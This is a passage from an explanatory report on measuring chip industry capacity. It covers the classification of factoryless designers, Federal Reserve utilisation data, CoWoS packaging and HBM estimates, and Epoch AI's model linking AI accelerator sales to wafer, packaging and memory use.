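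International guidance has moved towards treating factoryless chip companies as manufacturers. Under the fourth revision of the United Nations' industrial classification, from 2008, a company that outsourced all its production was a manufacturer only if it owned the materials. This test is hard to apply to chips because a company may own some of the materials and not others. A foundry normally buys the blank wafers, for example, but NVIDIA buys the memory that goes into its accelerators. The fifth revision, which the UN Statistical Commission endorsed in 2023, puts more weight on intellectual property and control of production, and classifies factoryless producers as manufacturers. Countries adopt the revisions at their own pace, and the United States uses its own classification system.

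### The same chips in three sets of accounts

An invented example shows how much the classification can matter. A batch of chips takes 20,000 wafers and $200 million of materials, and sells for $1 billion. If a foundry makes the chips, it buys the materials and charges the designer $400 million. After subtracting these purchases, the foundry's value added is $200 million and the designer's is $600 million. (To keep things simple, each company has one establishment and no other costs.)

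| Arrangement | Wafers made in the US | US manufacturing value added, designer classed as trader | US manufacturing value added, designer classed as manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American integrated company with a US fab | 20,000 | $800 million | $800 million |
| American designer and a US foundry | 20,000 | $200 million | $800 million |
| American designer and a Taiwanese foundry | 0 | $0 | $600 million |

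With a US foundry, the country has the same fab and sells the same chips as it would with the integrated company, but its manufacturing value added is three-quarters lower if the designer counts as a trader. If the foundry is Taiwanese, the United States can report $600 million of chip manufacturing without processing any wafers.

Sales figures can also count the same output twice. The integrated company has manufacturing sales of $1 billion. If the US foundry and the designer both count as manufacturers, their sales total $1.4 billion, because the designer's price includes the $400 million it paid the foundry. Value added avoids this double counting, so it is the better measure for comparing countries that organise production differently.

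### The Federal Reserve's capacity series

The US Federal Reserve publishes monthly estimates of output, capacity and utilisation for American industry, including semiconductors, where utilisation fell to 64% early in 2009.

Much of the evidence comes from the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization, which the Census Bureau runs for the Federal Reserve and the Defense Department. The survey asks a sample of plants for the value of what they produced and the value of what they could have produced at full capability. Respondents estimate the second figure by assuming normal operating conditions, the plant's usual mix of products and only the machines already in place.

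The Federal Reserve defines capacity as the greatest output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, after normal downtime and with enough materials available. This definition is closer to an engineer's practical capacity than to the theoretical maximum. A shortage of materials therefore lowers utilisation but leaves capacity unchanged.

To turn the survey into a capacity series, Federal Reserve economists start from their index of production:

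capacity index = production index ÷ utilisation rate

If the production index is 120 and the plants report 80% utilisation, the implied capacity is 150. Economists then adjust this figure using other evidence, such as equipment investment, so that survey errors do not cause false jumps in capacity.

The Federal Reserve adjusts the value of chip production for changes in price and quality, so neither index counts wafers. If a fab starts making much better chips on the same number of wafers, its measured output and capacity can both rise. This is useful for studying economic growth, but converting either index into wafer starts per month requires a separate estimate of each wafer's value.

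The industry category combines semiconductors with other electronic components, including circuit boards, capacitors and connectors, and does not separate advanced logic from older chips. Utilisation across the category could therefore be low during a shortage of 3nm capacity if demand for ordinary components was weak.

The series covers plants in the United States, whoever owns them. American production and capacity therefore include wafers from TSMC's fab in Arizona, but not those TSMC makes for NVIDIA in Taiwan.

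## Measuring packaging and memory capacity

Packaging or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can limit the supply of accelerators even when processor fabs have spare capacity. Most capacity figures for both are outsiders' estimates.

### What a wafer means on a CoWoS line

TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) describes the two steps of CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). In the chip-on-wafer step, machines attach finished dies to the interposer. In the wafer-on-substrate step, they bond the interposer to the substrate underneath. A CoWoS line with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month can therefore attach dies made on other lines to 100,000 wafers' worth of interposers each month.

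The "wafer" in a packaging capacity figure may not be a slice of silicon. In CoWoS-S, an older version of CoWoS, each interposer is a single piece of silicon. Chip Scale Review (2023) reported that yield losses became too high for very large pieces, so TSMC was going to recommend CoWoS-L, which sets small silicon bridges into a layer of other material. The line still handles CoWoS-L interposers on a 300mm disc, so capacity figures look the same for both versions.

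The bridges need their own silicon wafers. JPMorgan's analysts reported in January 2026 that TSMC had begun using some of its 65nm fab capacity for bridges and interposers, according to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026). Adding CoWoS capacity to fab capacity may therefore count some interposers twice, once when TSMC makes them and again when it mounts dies on them.

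### Larger interposers, fewer packages

Engineers measure an interposer's area in multiples of the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 830 square millimetres. The table shows how many square interposers fit on a 300mm wafer in a symmetrical grid, with 3 millimetres left unused at the rim and 0.2 millimetres between neighbours.

| Interposer size, in exposures | Area (mm²) | Packages per wafer | Share of wafer area used |
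|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,660 | 29 | 68% |
| 3.5 | 2,905 | 16 | 66% |
| 5 | 4,150 | 12 | 70% |
| 9.5 | 7,885 | 5 | 56% |
| 14 | 11,620 | 2 | 33% |

TrendForce (2025) reports that TSMC aims to mass-produce interposers with an area of 9.5 lithography exposures by 2027, up from 3.5, for packages with 12 or more HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware describes plans for 14 exposures and 24 stacks before the end of the decade.

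Suppose a line handles 70,000 wafers a month with interposers of 3.5 exposures, enough for 1.12 million packages. If TSMC doubles the line's capacity and its customers move to interposers of 5 exposures, the line can fill 1.68 million packages, only 50% more. At 9.5 exposures, the doubled line would fill 700,000, fewer than before the expansion. Each of these larger packages would hold more processors and memory, so total computing power need not fall, but a forecast of accelerator numbers based on wafer growth would be far too high.

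JPMorgan's forecasts for Google's AI chips (TPUs) show the same effect. Deep News gives 3.7 million TPUs for 2026 and 5 million for 2027, an increase of 35%. Over the same period, the CoWoS wafers for Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google produce the chips, rise by 63%, from 248,000 to 405,000. That is about 15 TPUs per wafer in 2026 and 12 in 2027. The true ratios could be higher, because some of Broadcom's wafers may carry chips for other customers.

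Packaging yield has a much smaller effect on the count. Fewer than one package in 50 fails, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). But each failure is expensive because the memory and processor dies in the package are usually lost too.

### Where CoWoS figures come from

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that TSMC has given a growth rate of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. That would make capacity at least about 19 times as large in 2027 as in 2022 (1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9), but, as with its newest fab lines, TSMC gave no starting figure.

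Most estimates begin with the companies that sell TSMC its packaging machines. In July 2026, suppliers told the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES that they judged TSMC's expansion plans by the size of its new plants, the pace of construction and the forecast of 2027 equipment needs that TSMC had given them early in the year (*傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢*, 2026). The English version, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), attributes the resulting figure of at least 200,000 wafers a month to "market chatter". TSMC had not yet divided the orders among its suppliers, and machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

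Brokers also make their own enquiries to estimate capacity. In *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026), KGI raised its forecast of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 because it thought TSMC would probably convert part of a planned plant from another packaging method to CoWoS. KGI expected this to add only about 1% to TSMC's revenue in 2027, because most of the expansion would come in the second half of the year.

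For the end of 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. Most reports since the summer give about 130,000 or more. The two differ mainly because forecasts kept rising:

- In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected 88,000 and thought a shortage in 2026 unlikely.
- That November, Morgan Stanley went from 100,000 to at least 120,000–130,000, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025).
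- In July 2026, TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reported that the Japanese broker Mizuho had gone from 120,000 to 140,000.

According to equipment makers cited in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese repost of the DIGITIMES story, TSMC originally planned 110,000 for the end of 2026, but the figure then passed 130,000. The top of Epoch AI's range matches the original plan, so 130,000 is the better estimate. Epoch AI's published results stop at the end of 2025, so its low figure for 2026 does not affect them.

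The table lists capacity estimates for TSMC's own lines, in wafers a month. The last column shows outsourced capacity where the same source lists it separately. The 2028 figure comes from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), a newsletter's summary of another TechNews story.

| End of | TSMC's capacity | Source and date | Outsourced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI | not given |
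| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI | not given |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI | not given |
| 2026 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES, June 2025 | not given as a monthly rate |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI | not given |
| 2026 | 115,000 | JPMorgan, in Deep News, January 2026 | 12,000–15,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce, June 2026 | 50,000–60,000 |
| 2026 | 140,000 | Mizuho, in TechNews, July 2026 | not given |
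| 2026 | 130,000–140,000 | TrendForce, August 2026 | not given |
| 2027 | 170,000 | KGI, March 2026 | not given |
| 2027 | about 200,000; optimists expect 240,000–260,000 | Eastmoney, July 2026 | not given |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 | not given |

Agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because trade sites repeat each other's stories and brokers talk to many of the same suppliers. The similar figures from the summer of 2026 may come from only a few people.

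### Year-end rates and annual totals

As with a growing fab, multiplying the year-end monthly rate by 12 overstates CoWoS capacity for the year. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 135,000 during 2026, it can process 1.23 million wafers that year, but the year-end rate multiplied by 12 gives 1.62 million.

This affects estimates of NVIDIA's share. TrendForce cites a report that NVIDIA has reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, "more than 50%" of TSMC's capacity. That many wafers would be 65% to 69% of 1.23 million but about half of 1.62 million, so whoever calculated the share may have used the year-end rate. JPMorgan's January forecast put NVIDIA's allocation lower, at 700,000 wafers.

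### Outsourced CoWoS

TSMC's partners add to total packaging capacity only if they do the chip-on-wafer step. Packaging contractors (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor have long done the wafer-on-substrate step under licence, using interposers on which TSMC has already mounted the chips. TSMC's own figure includes those wafers. If TSMC mounts chips on 100,000 wafers and ASE finishes 40,000 of them, the combined total is still 100,000 wafers.

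JPMorgan's estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 outsourced wafers covers only the chip-on-wafer step. TrendForce estimates 50,000 to 60,000 outsourced wafers, without specifying the step, as part of an industry total near 200,000 in 2026. That total is different from the 200,000 that suppliers expect from TSMC alone in 2027. TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) gives another estimate, in which ASE alone reaches 20,000 to 25,000.

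DIGITIMES uses a wider category, "CoWoS-like", which also covers similar packaging by companies such as SJ Semiconductor, a contractor with orders from Huawei. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast combined CoWoS and CoWoS-like capacity of 1.313 million wafers for 2026. CoWoS-like packaging accounts for 28% of that total, and some of the total would be of no use to an American chip designer.

The division of packaging work between TSMC and its partners is also changing. In August 2026, TrendForce reported that TSMC had decided to outsource more chip-on-wafer work. TrendForce also described a plan by chip designers to have TSMC ship finished processor wafers directly to ASE or its subsidiary SPIL, which would do both packaging steps. Accelerators made this way would use none of TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

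### Packaging that does not fit the unit

Intel's rival method, EMIB, connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, under the dies' edges, instead of a full-size interposer. Because an EMIB line has no interposer wafers to count, its capacity is easier to state in substrates or finished packages. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Intel is offering a version called EMIB-T for custom AI chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. If a customer moved 160,000 chips a month from CoWoS to EMIB-T, at 16 packages per wafer, the move would free 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month without increasing the number of chips made.

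TSMC plans to replace the round wafer with a square panel, using a method called CoPoS. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* advertises "more than five times the usable area", but a panel 310 millimetres on each side has only 1.36 times the area of a 300mm wafer. The gain in packages depends on their size. With the same margins as before, a panel holds 16 interposers of 5 exposures, while a wafer holds 12. At 9.5 exposures, a panel holds nine instead of five, and at 14 it holds four instead of two. No fixed factor can therefore convert panels to wafers the way 2.25 converts 300mm wafers to 200mm ones. TrendForce reports that pilot production should start in mid-2027 and full-scale production in 2028 or 2029, so capacity figures for those years may mix the two units.

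OSATs package many kinds of chip and often count packages. For testing, the scarce resource is time on the test machines:

packages tested per month = testers × hours available × packages tested at once ÷ hours per test

Suppose a plant has 200 testers that each run 612 hours a month and test one accelerator at a time for 30 minutes. It can test 244,800 accelerators a month. If the next model needs 45 minutes, that falls to 163,200. If the same testers also suit simple chips that take 30 seconds each, the plant could test 14.7 million of those a month, so its capacity in packages is meaningless unless the product is specified.

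Counting finished accelerators avoids these problems. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million. If TSMC's capacity grows from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 over the year, it can process about 1.98 million wafers, which works out to about 11 accelerators per wafer. The table of interposer sizes gives 12 per wafer at 5 exposures, so the shipment and capacity forecasts are roughly compatible. The comparison is loose because accelerators vary in size and some CoWoS wafers carry other server chips.

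### Four ways to count HBM

Memory makers and analysts count HBM in DRAM wafers, finished stacks, bits or dollars. Stacks are convenient because each accelerator has a known number of them, but stacks can hold different amounts of memory. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 accelerators both have eight stacks, but the B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory and the B300 has 288, because its stacks have 12 layers of DRAM instead of eight. The same number of stacks therefore requires 50% more good DRAM dies for the B300.

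As with other memory, the number of HBM wafers cannot be calculated from bit counts alone. Dollar figures are often the easiest to find, since some suppliers disclose HBM revenue. Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars to estimate each chip designer's share, using a market of about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Spending therefore grew by 94%, but if the price per gigabyte had risen by 20%, the amount of memory would have grown by only 62%.

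HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits, according to SemiAnalysis figures in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The ratio could approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. HBM needs more wafer capacity partly because vertical connections and the circuits for a very wide data link take up area on each die, leaving fewer bits per square millimetre. Some stacks also fail during assembly. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of going on correctly, only 78% of stacks will work. If HBM also needed 2.3 times the area per bit, for example, the ratio would be 2.3 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.9.

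Without wafer counts from the memory makers, outsiders have to infer HBM's share of DRAM wafers. With b for HBM's share of all DRAM bits and k for the wafer ratio:

HBM's share of DRAM wafers = kb ÷ (kb + 1 − b)

| HBM's share of bits | Share of wafers if k = 3 | Share of wafers if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% | 31% |
| 15% | 35% | 41% |

The number of wafers needed can also be estimated from the number of accelerators. Epoch AI gives the standard footprint of an HBM stack as 11 by 11 millimetres. If the DRAM dies are about that size, around 520 fit on a wafer. If 65% of those end up in working stacks, each wafer supplies about 340 dies. If all 26 million accelerators in the DIGITIMES forecast for 2027 had 96 DRAM dies each, as Rubin does, they would need about 7.3 million wafers. That is around 600,000 a month, equal to the combined capacity of four very large memory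 fabs. Many accelerators carry less memory than Rubin, so the true figure is probably lower.

DRAM wafers may not be the limit on HBM either. In March 2026, KGI cut its estimate of Rubin's share of NVIDIA's CoWoS allocation for the year from over 50% to below 50%. It attributed the cut to SK Hynix's HBM4, because a redesign of the logic base die could delay shipments by about three months, which more DRAM wafers would not prevent. JPMorgan's analysts had also cut their Rubin forecast in January, but they raised their forecast for an older NVIDIA product, so the packaging lines would still be in use.

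### Why wafers from different lines do not add up

SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of smartphone makers' 3nm wafer starts to AI could supply about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators, according to The Decoder. Those wafers would supply only the processors. The table shows the estimated numbers of processor, DRAM and CoWoS wafers that the accelerators would need, assuming a 70% yield of processor dies, 340 usable DRAM dies per wafer, and 12 packages per CoWoS wafer with a 98% yield.

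| Kind of wafer | What each accelerator needs | Wafers for 700,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2 processor dies | 31,000 |
| DRAM | 96 memory dies | 198,000 |
| CoWoS | 1 interposer | 60,000 |

The 700,000 accelerators require 289,000 wafers in total, but the three kinds of wafer are not interchangeable. A DRAM line cannot make processors, and a CoWoS line needs both processors and memory before it can package anything. The line that can support the fewest accelerators therefore limits total output.

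Here are two invented sites, each with a combined capacity of 100,000 wafers a month. The calculation uses the same assumptions and ignores the small logic dies that each accelerator also needs.

| Line | Site A: wafers | Site A: accelerators possible | Site B: wafers | Site B: accelerators possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,000 | 224,000 | 40,000 | 896,000 |
| DRAM | 70,000 | 248,000 | 20,000 | 71,000 |
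| CoWoS | 20,000 | 235,000 | 40,000 | 470,000 |
| **Total wafers and actual output** | **100,000** | **224,000** | **100,000** | **71,000** |

Site A can make three times as many accelerators as Site B with the same total capacity. If Site B's owner bought enough HBM from other companies, the site could make 470,000 accelerators a month, more than twice as many as Site A, with its own capacity still at 100,000 wafers.

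## Working back from AI chip sales to wafers

Capacity figures describe what suppliers could make. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, by taking the number of accelerators that companies have sold and calculating how many wafers went into them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model that does this for the four leading American designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. For each component, Epoch AI calculates

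designer's share = amount that went into its chips ÷ total supply

The components are logic wafers made on 3nm and 5nm processes, CoWoS wafers, and HBM. TSMC's 4nm process belongs to the 5nm family, so it counts as 5nm here.

### From sales to the date of production

The model begins with the number of accelerators each designer sold, which companies rarely publish. Epoch AI infers most of these numbers from revenue. For Google's TPUs, it uses Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for a quarter in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking chips and attributed 85% of the rest to TPUs, which left about $5.5 billion. It then used assumptions about prices and the mix of TPU models to estimate 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 261,000 to 628,000. That width is fairly typical, since most of the intervals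 in Epoch AI's sales data span a factor of about two, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes an accelerator's logic wafers 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold and begins packaging eight weeks before. A quarter has 13 weeks, so Epoch assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers for a quarter's sales to the previous quarter and 3/13 to the quarter of the sale. For CoWoS packaging and HBM, it uses a simple split of two-thirds to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of the sale. If a designer sells 1.3 million accelerators in the second quarter, the logic wafers for 1 million of them count towards the first quarter, as do the packaging and HBM for about 867,000.

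These dates are for finished wafers, because Epoch AI compares them with TSMC's shipments. To compare them with a fab's wafer starts, one would also have to subtract the fab's cycle time.

Unsold accelerators also used wafers. NVIDIA's inventory of $21.4 billion in January 2026 consisted of $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of this inventory to AI chips and divides that value by its estimate of the production cost per chip. It treats the H200 separately. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and at Epoch AI's estimated cost of $3,480 each, they account for $2.4 billion of the finished goods. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the unfinished goods had reached packaging and had therefore used CoWoS capacity and memory as well as logic wafers.

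It also adds back chips that export rules made unsellable. NVIDIA wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory in 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

### From accelerators to wafers

With the number of dies per package written out, the formula for logic wafers is

logic wafers = units × dies per package ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI's version has no separate term for dies per package because its figure for dies per wafer already accounts for them. The formula includes packaging yield because when a package fails, its processor dies are lost too.

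Take an accelerator with two processor dies of 800 square millimetres and eight HBM stacks, much like Rubin without its small input and output dies. At 64 dies per 300mm wafer and a yield of 70%, each wafer has 44.8 working dies, enough for 22.4 accelerators. Epoch AI uses a packaging yield of 95–99% for the older CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L. At 95%, each logic wafer supplies 21.3 finished accelerators, and a million accelerators need about 47,000 wafers. (Epoch AI also leaves out a 3mm rim around the wafer. That lowers the count from 64 dies to about 62 and raises the number of wafers by roughly 4%.)

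The formula for packaging is simpler:

CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

To estimate the number of packages per wafer, Epoch AI lays out the dies and memory stacks on an imaginary interposer. In this example, the two processor dies take up 1,600 square millimetres and the eight stacks, at 11 by 11 millimetres each, take up 968. With the processors side by side, four stacks above them and four below, everything fits on a square about 54 millimetres on a side, or about 2,900 square millimetres. A wafer holds 16 of these squares. At a 95% packaging yield, each CoWoS wafer gives 15.2 accelerators, so a million accelerators need about 66,000 CoWoS wafers.

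They also need 8.4 million HBM stacks, including those lost in failed packages. Epoch AI counts memory in dollars instead:

HBM spending = units × gigabytes per unit × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

At 288 gigabytes each and an illustrative price of $15 per gigabyte, the memory for a million accelerators would cost about $4.5 billion.

### The smallest of three limits

The same ratios show how many accelerators a given supply allows, which is the smallest of

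- logic wafers × 21.3
- HBM stacks × 0.95 ÷ 8
- CoWoS wafers × 15.2

Suppose suppliers can provide 10,000 logic wafers, 1.7 million HBM stacks and 15,000 CoWoS wafers a month. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time, in thousands of accelerators.

| Change | Logic limit | Memory limit | Packaging limit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 202 | 228 | **202** |
| 20% more logic wafers | 255 | 202 | 228 | **202** |
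| 20% more HBM stacks | 213 | 242 | 228 | **213** |
| Die yield falls to 60% | 182 | 202 | 228 | **182** |
| Larger interposers, 12 per wafer | 213 | 202 | 171 | **171** |
| Packaging yield rises to 98% | 220 | 208 | 235 | **208** |

Adding logic wafers would not raise output here, because memory is the limit. A 20% increase in memory would raise output by only 5%, at which point logic becomes the limit. Improving packaging yield would also raise output, even though the packaging lines have spare capacity, because fewer memory stacks would be lost in failed packages.

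The three limits in the first row are within 13% of each other, so an outsider whose estimate of die yield is off by ten percentage points could easily identify the wrong bottleneck.

### Estimating total supply

To turn TSMC's revenue from each process into wafers, Epoch AI divides it by an assumed price per wafer, with a central value of $20,000 for 3nm and $17,500 for 5nm. For the last quarter of 2025:

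3nm: $8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 400,000 wafers

5nm: $10.08 billion ÷ $17,500 = 576,000 wafers

It then assumes TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity for these processes and divides TSMC's wafer count by 0.9 to estimate the world total. For 2025, this gives about 3.4 million wafers at TSMC and 3.8 million worldwide. The 3.4 million were only 23% of the wafers TSMC shipped that year, although these two processes brought in most of its wafer revenue.

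For CoWoS, Epoch AI interpolates linearly between year-end capacity figures from the trade press, which gives about 645,000 wafers for 2025. For HBM, it estimates total market revenue by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. For example, if SK Hynix earned $4 billion from HBM in a quarter and had half the market, the whole market would be $8 billion. The quarterly estimates for 2025 add up to about $35 billion, close to Micron's figure for the year.

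These totals measure slightly different things. The CoWoS total is what the lines could have processed, while the logic total is based on wafers TSMC sold and the HBM total on sales in dollars. Idle capacity therefore lowers the four designers' share of CoWoS but not their share of logic.

### What the four designers used in 2025

In 2025, the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS capacity, 90% of HBM by value, and 10% of advanced logic wafers. NVIDIA alone used 7.4% of advanced logic wafers.

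| Designer | Share of CoWoS | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 8.6% | 7% |
| Amazon | about 7% (the remainder) | 6% |
| **All four** | **87%** | **90%** |

Ten per cent of the logic supply is around 380,000 wafers. TSMC made most of them, and the total equals about 2.5% of all the wafers it shipped that year. TSMC's total capacity is therefore nearly useless for tracking AI chips, because the other 97% or so could grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

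NVIDIA's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market roughly doubled. One reason is that each chip carries more memory. The H100, NVIDIA's main accelerator in 2023, has 80 gigabytes, compared with 288 in the B300.

An earlier Epoch AI page, dated March 2026, puts the 2025 shares at over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM and about 12% for logic. Much of the difference comes from the dates. In March, Epoch AI assumed that logic wafers were finished 16 weeks before a sale, so it compared chips sold in 2025 with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025. TSMC was making fewer wafers then, and the worldwide total was 3.2 to 3.5 million instead of 3.8 million. The 380,000 wafers in the newer estimate would be about 11% of that smaller total. The March page also used lower totals for CoWoS and HBM.

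Epoch AI also changed how it treated inventory between the two versions. In March it assumed that half, rather than 70%, of the unfinished chips had reached packaging.

Another likely cause is Epoch AI's revised estimate for Trainium2, one of Amazon's accelerators. Eleven days after the March page, Epoch AI cut the estimate from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed some volumes, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. In the newer model, Amazon's 7% share of CoWoS covers about 1.2 million chips. The 1.1 million chips removed would have nearly doubled Amazon's CoWoS use if all of them had fallen in 2025.

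Among the smaller inconsistencies, Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the lag for logic wafers as 12 weeks rather than 10. None of the inconsistencies affects the main finding, because most of the advanced wafers go to other customers whether the logic share is 10% or 12%.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

The quarterly shares changed a good deal over the two years.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
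|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

At the end of 2024, the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so packaging was probably the tightest limit. TSMC then expanded its lines, and their share fell to 83% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share of memory rose as Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200 and B300, replaced chips that had much less memory.

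The exact timing of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of CoWoS use and supply in the first quarter of 2025 are so close that in many of its simulations the designers use more than existed. The 97% figure for HBM depends on assigning most of NVIDIA's year-end inventory to that quarter. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more. SK Hynix and Micron had also sold all of their HBM for the year, which is separate evidence for the change. The CoWoS total combines versions that were not equally scarce. In mid-2025, there were reports of unused CoWoS-S stock while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed scarce.

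The four designers' share of a component does not by itself show whether the component is a bottleneck or plentiful. Advanced logic was in heavy use throughout, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls it a "softer constraint" because AI companies could outbid other customers. If the four designers had wanted 10% more logic wafers in 2025, other customers would have had to give up only about 1% of theirs. The designers already accounted for 97% of HBM, so other buyers had almost none to give up.

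Epoch AI labels the remainder "Other". In logic, it is mostly phone and computer chips for companies such as Apple and Qualcomm, rather than spare capacity. For CoWoS, it includes chips from designers outside the four, as well as some capacity that was idle. In both cases, it also includes any error in the estimates for the four designers.

In the last quarter of 2024, for example, about $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36% of the market, did not go to the four designers. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks in that month alone. Epoch AI values these stacks at $1.3–1.7 billion, which is half or more of the $2.65 billion. Treating the 36% as unused supply would therefore have greatly overstated the HBM available for American chips.

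### How far the checks go

Epoch AI compared its results with other published estimates.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 3nm wafers, Q1 2025 | 244,000 | 215,000 (SemiAnalysis) | +13% |
| TSMC 3nm wafers, Q2 2025 | 302,000 | 285,000 (SemiAnalysis) | +6% |
| TSMC 3nm wafers, Q3 2025 | 332,000 | 300,000 (SemiAnalysis) | +11% |
| TSMC 3nm wafers, Q4 2025 | 400,000 | 385,000 (SemiAnalysis) | +4% |
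| NVIDIA's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JPMorgan) | −3% |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JPMorgan) | +6% |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JPMorgan, all of Broadcom) | −16% |

The price of a wafer could explain the gap in the 3nm estimates. Dividing TSMC's 3nm revenue for 2025 by SemiAnalysis' wafer count gives an average of about $21,600 per wafer, which is within Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000. The gap for Google may come from Broadcom's other customers, which JPMorgan does not list separately.

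It is hard to say how independent these estimates are. JPMorgan does not publish its method. Epoch AI takes its CoWoS capacity figures from SemiWiki, TrendForce and DIGITIMES, then cites SemiWiki's figures for AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS as agreeing with its own. Its sales estimates also draw on reports by analysts, who may talk to the same suppliers as JPMorgan's analysts. Epoch AI's model fits NVIDIA's disclosures partly because Epoch AI adjusted its assumptions. After it fixed an error in its code, the model gave a higher count of H100s and H200s than NVIDIA had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions.

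Two other comparisons seem more convincing. Epoch AI calculated from NVIDIA's write-down that export rules had stranded 600,000–700,000 H20s, which matches separate reports. This tests the estimated cost of making a chip, which the inventory calculation relies on. The packaging estimates can be checked against TSMC's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025 and used 87% of capacity, which implies that the full capacity was worth about $9.5 billion. Advanced packaging made up about 8% of TSMC's revenue that year, or $9.8 billion. This comparison is rough because that revenue includes other kinds of packaging and some CoWoS capacity was idle.

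Epoch AI expresses its uncertainty by running the model 10,000 times, each time drawing yields, prices and other inputs at random from a range. Some of the ranges are very wide, such as the 15% to 70% of AMD's inventory that it assumes to be AI accelerators. It models no inventory for Google and Amazon, whose partners hold their unfinished chips, so it probably understates what the two companies used.

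Die yields range from about 50% to 85%. For the accelerator with two large dies, a million chips would require about 66,000 wafers at a 50% yield and 39,000 at an 85% yield, instead of 47,000. Errors of this size can't overturn the finding for logic, because the four designers' share would reach 20% only if Epoch AI had underestimated the wafers used for their chips, or overestimated the total supply, by a factor of two.

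The HBM share is more sensitive to the assumed price per gigabyte because that price affects only the numerator. The designers' spending is gigabytes multiplied by the assumed price, while the size of the market comes from suppliers' revenue. If the true price was 10% lower than Epoch AI assumes, the designers' share was 81% rather than 90%, and other buyers' share was 19% rather than 10%.

### The 3nm shortage of 2026

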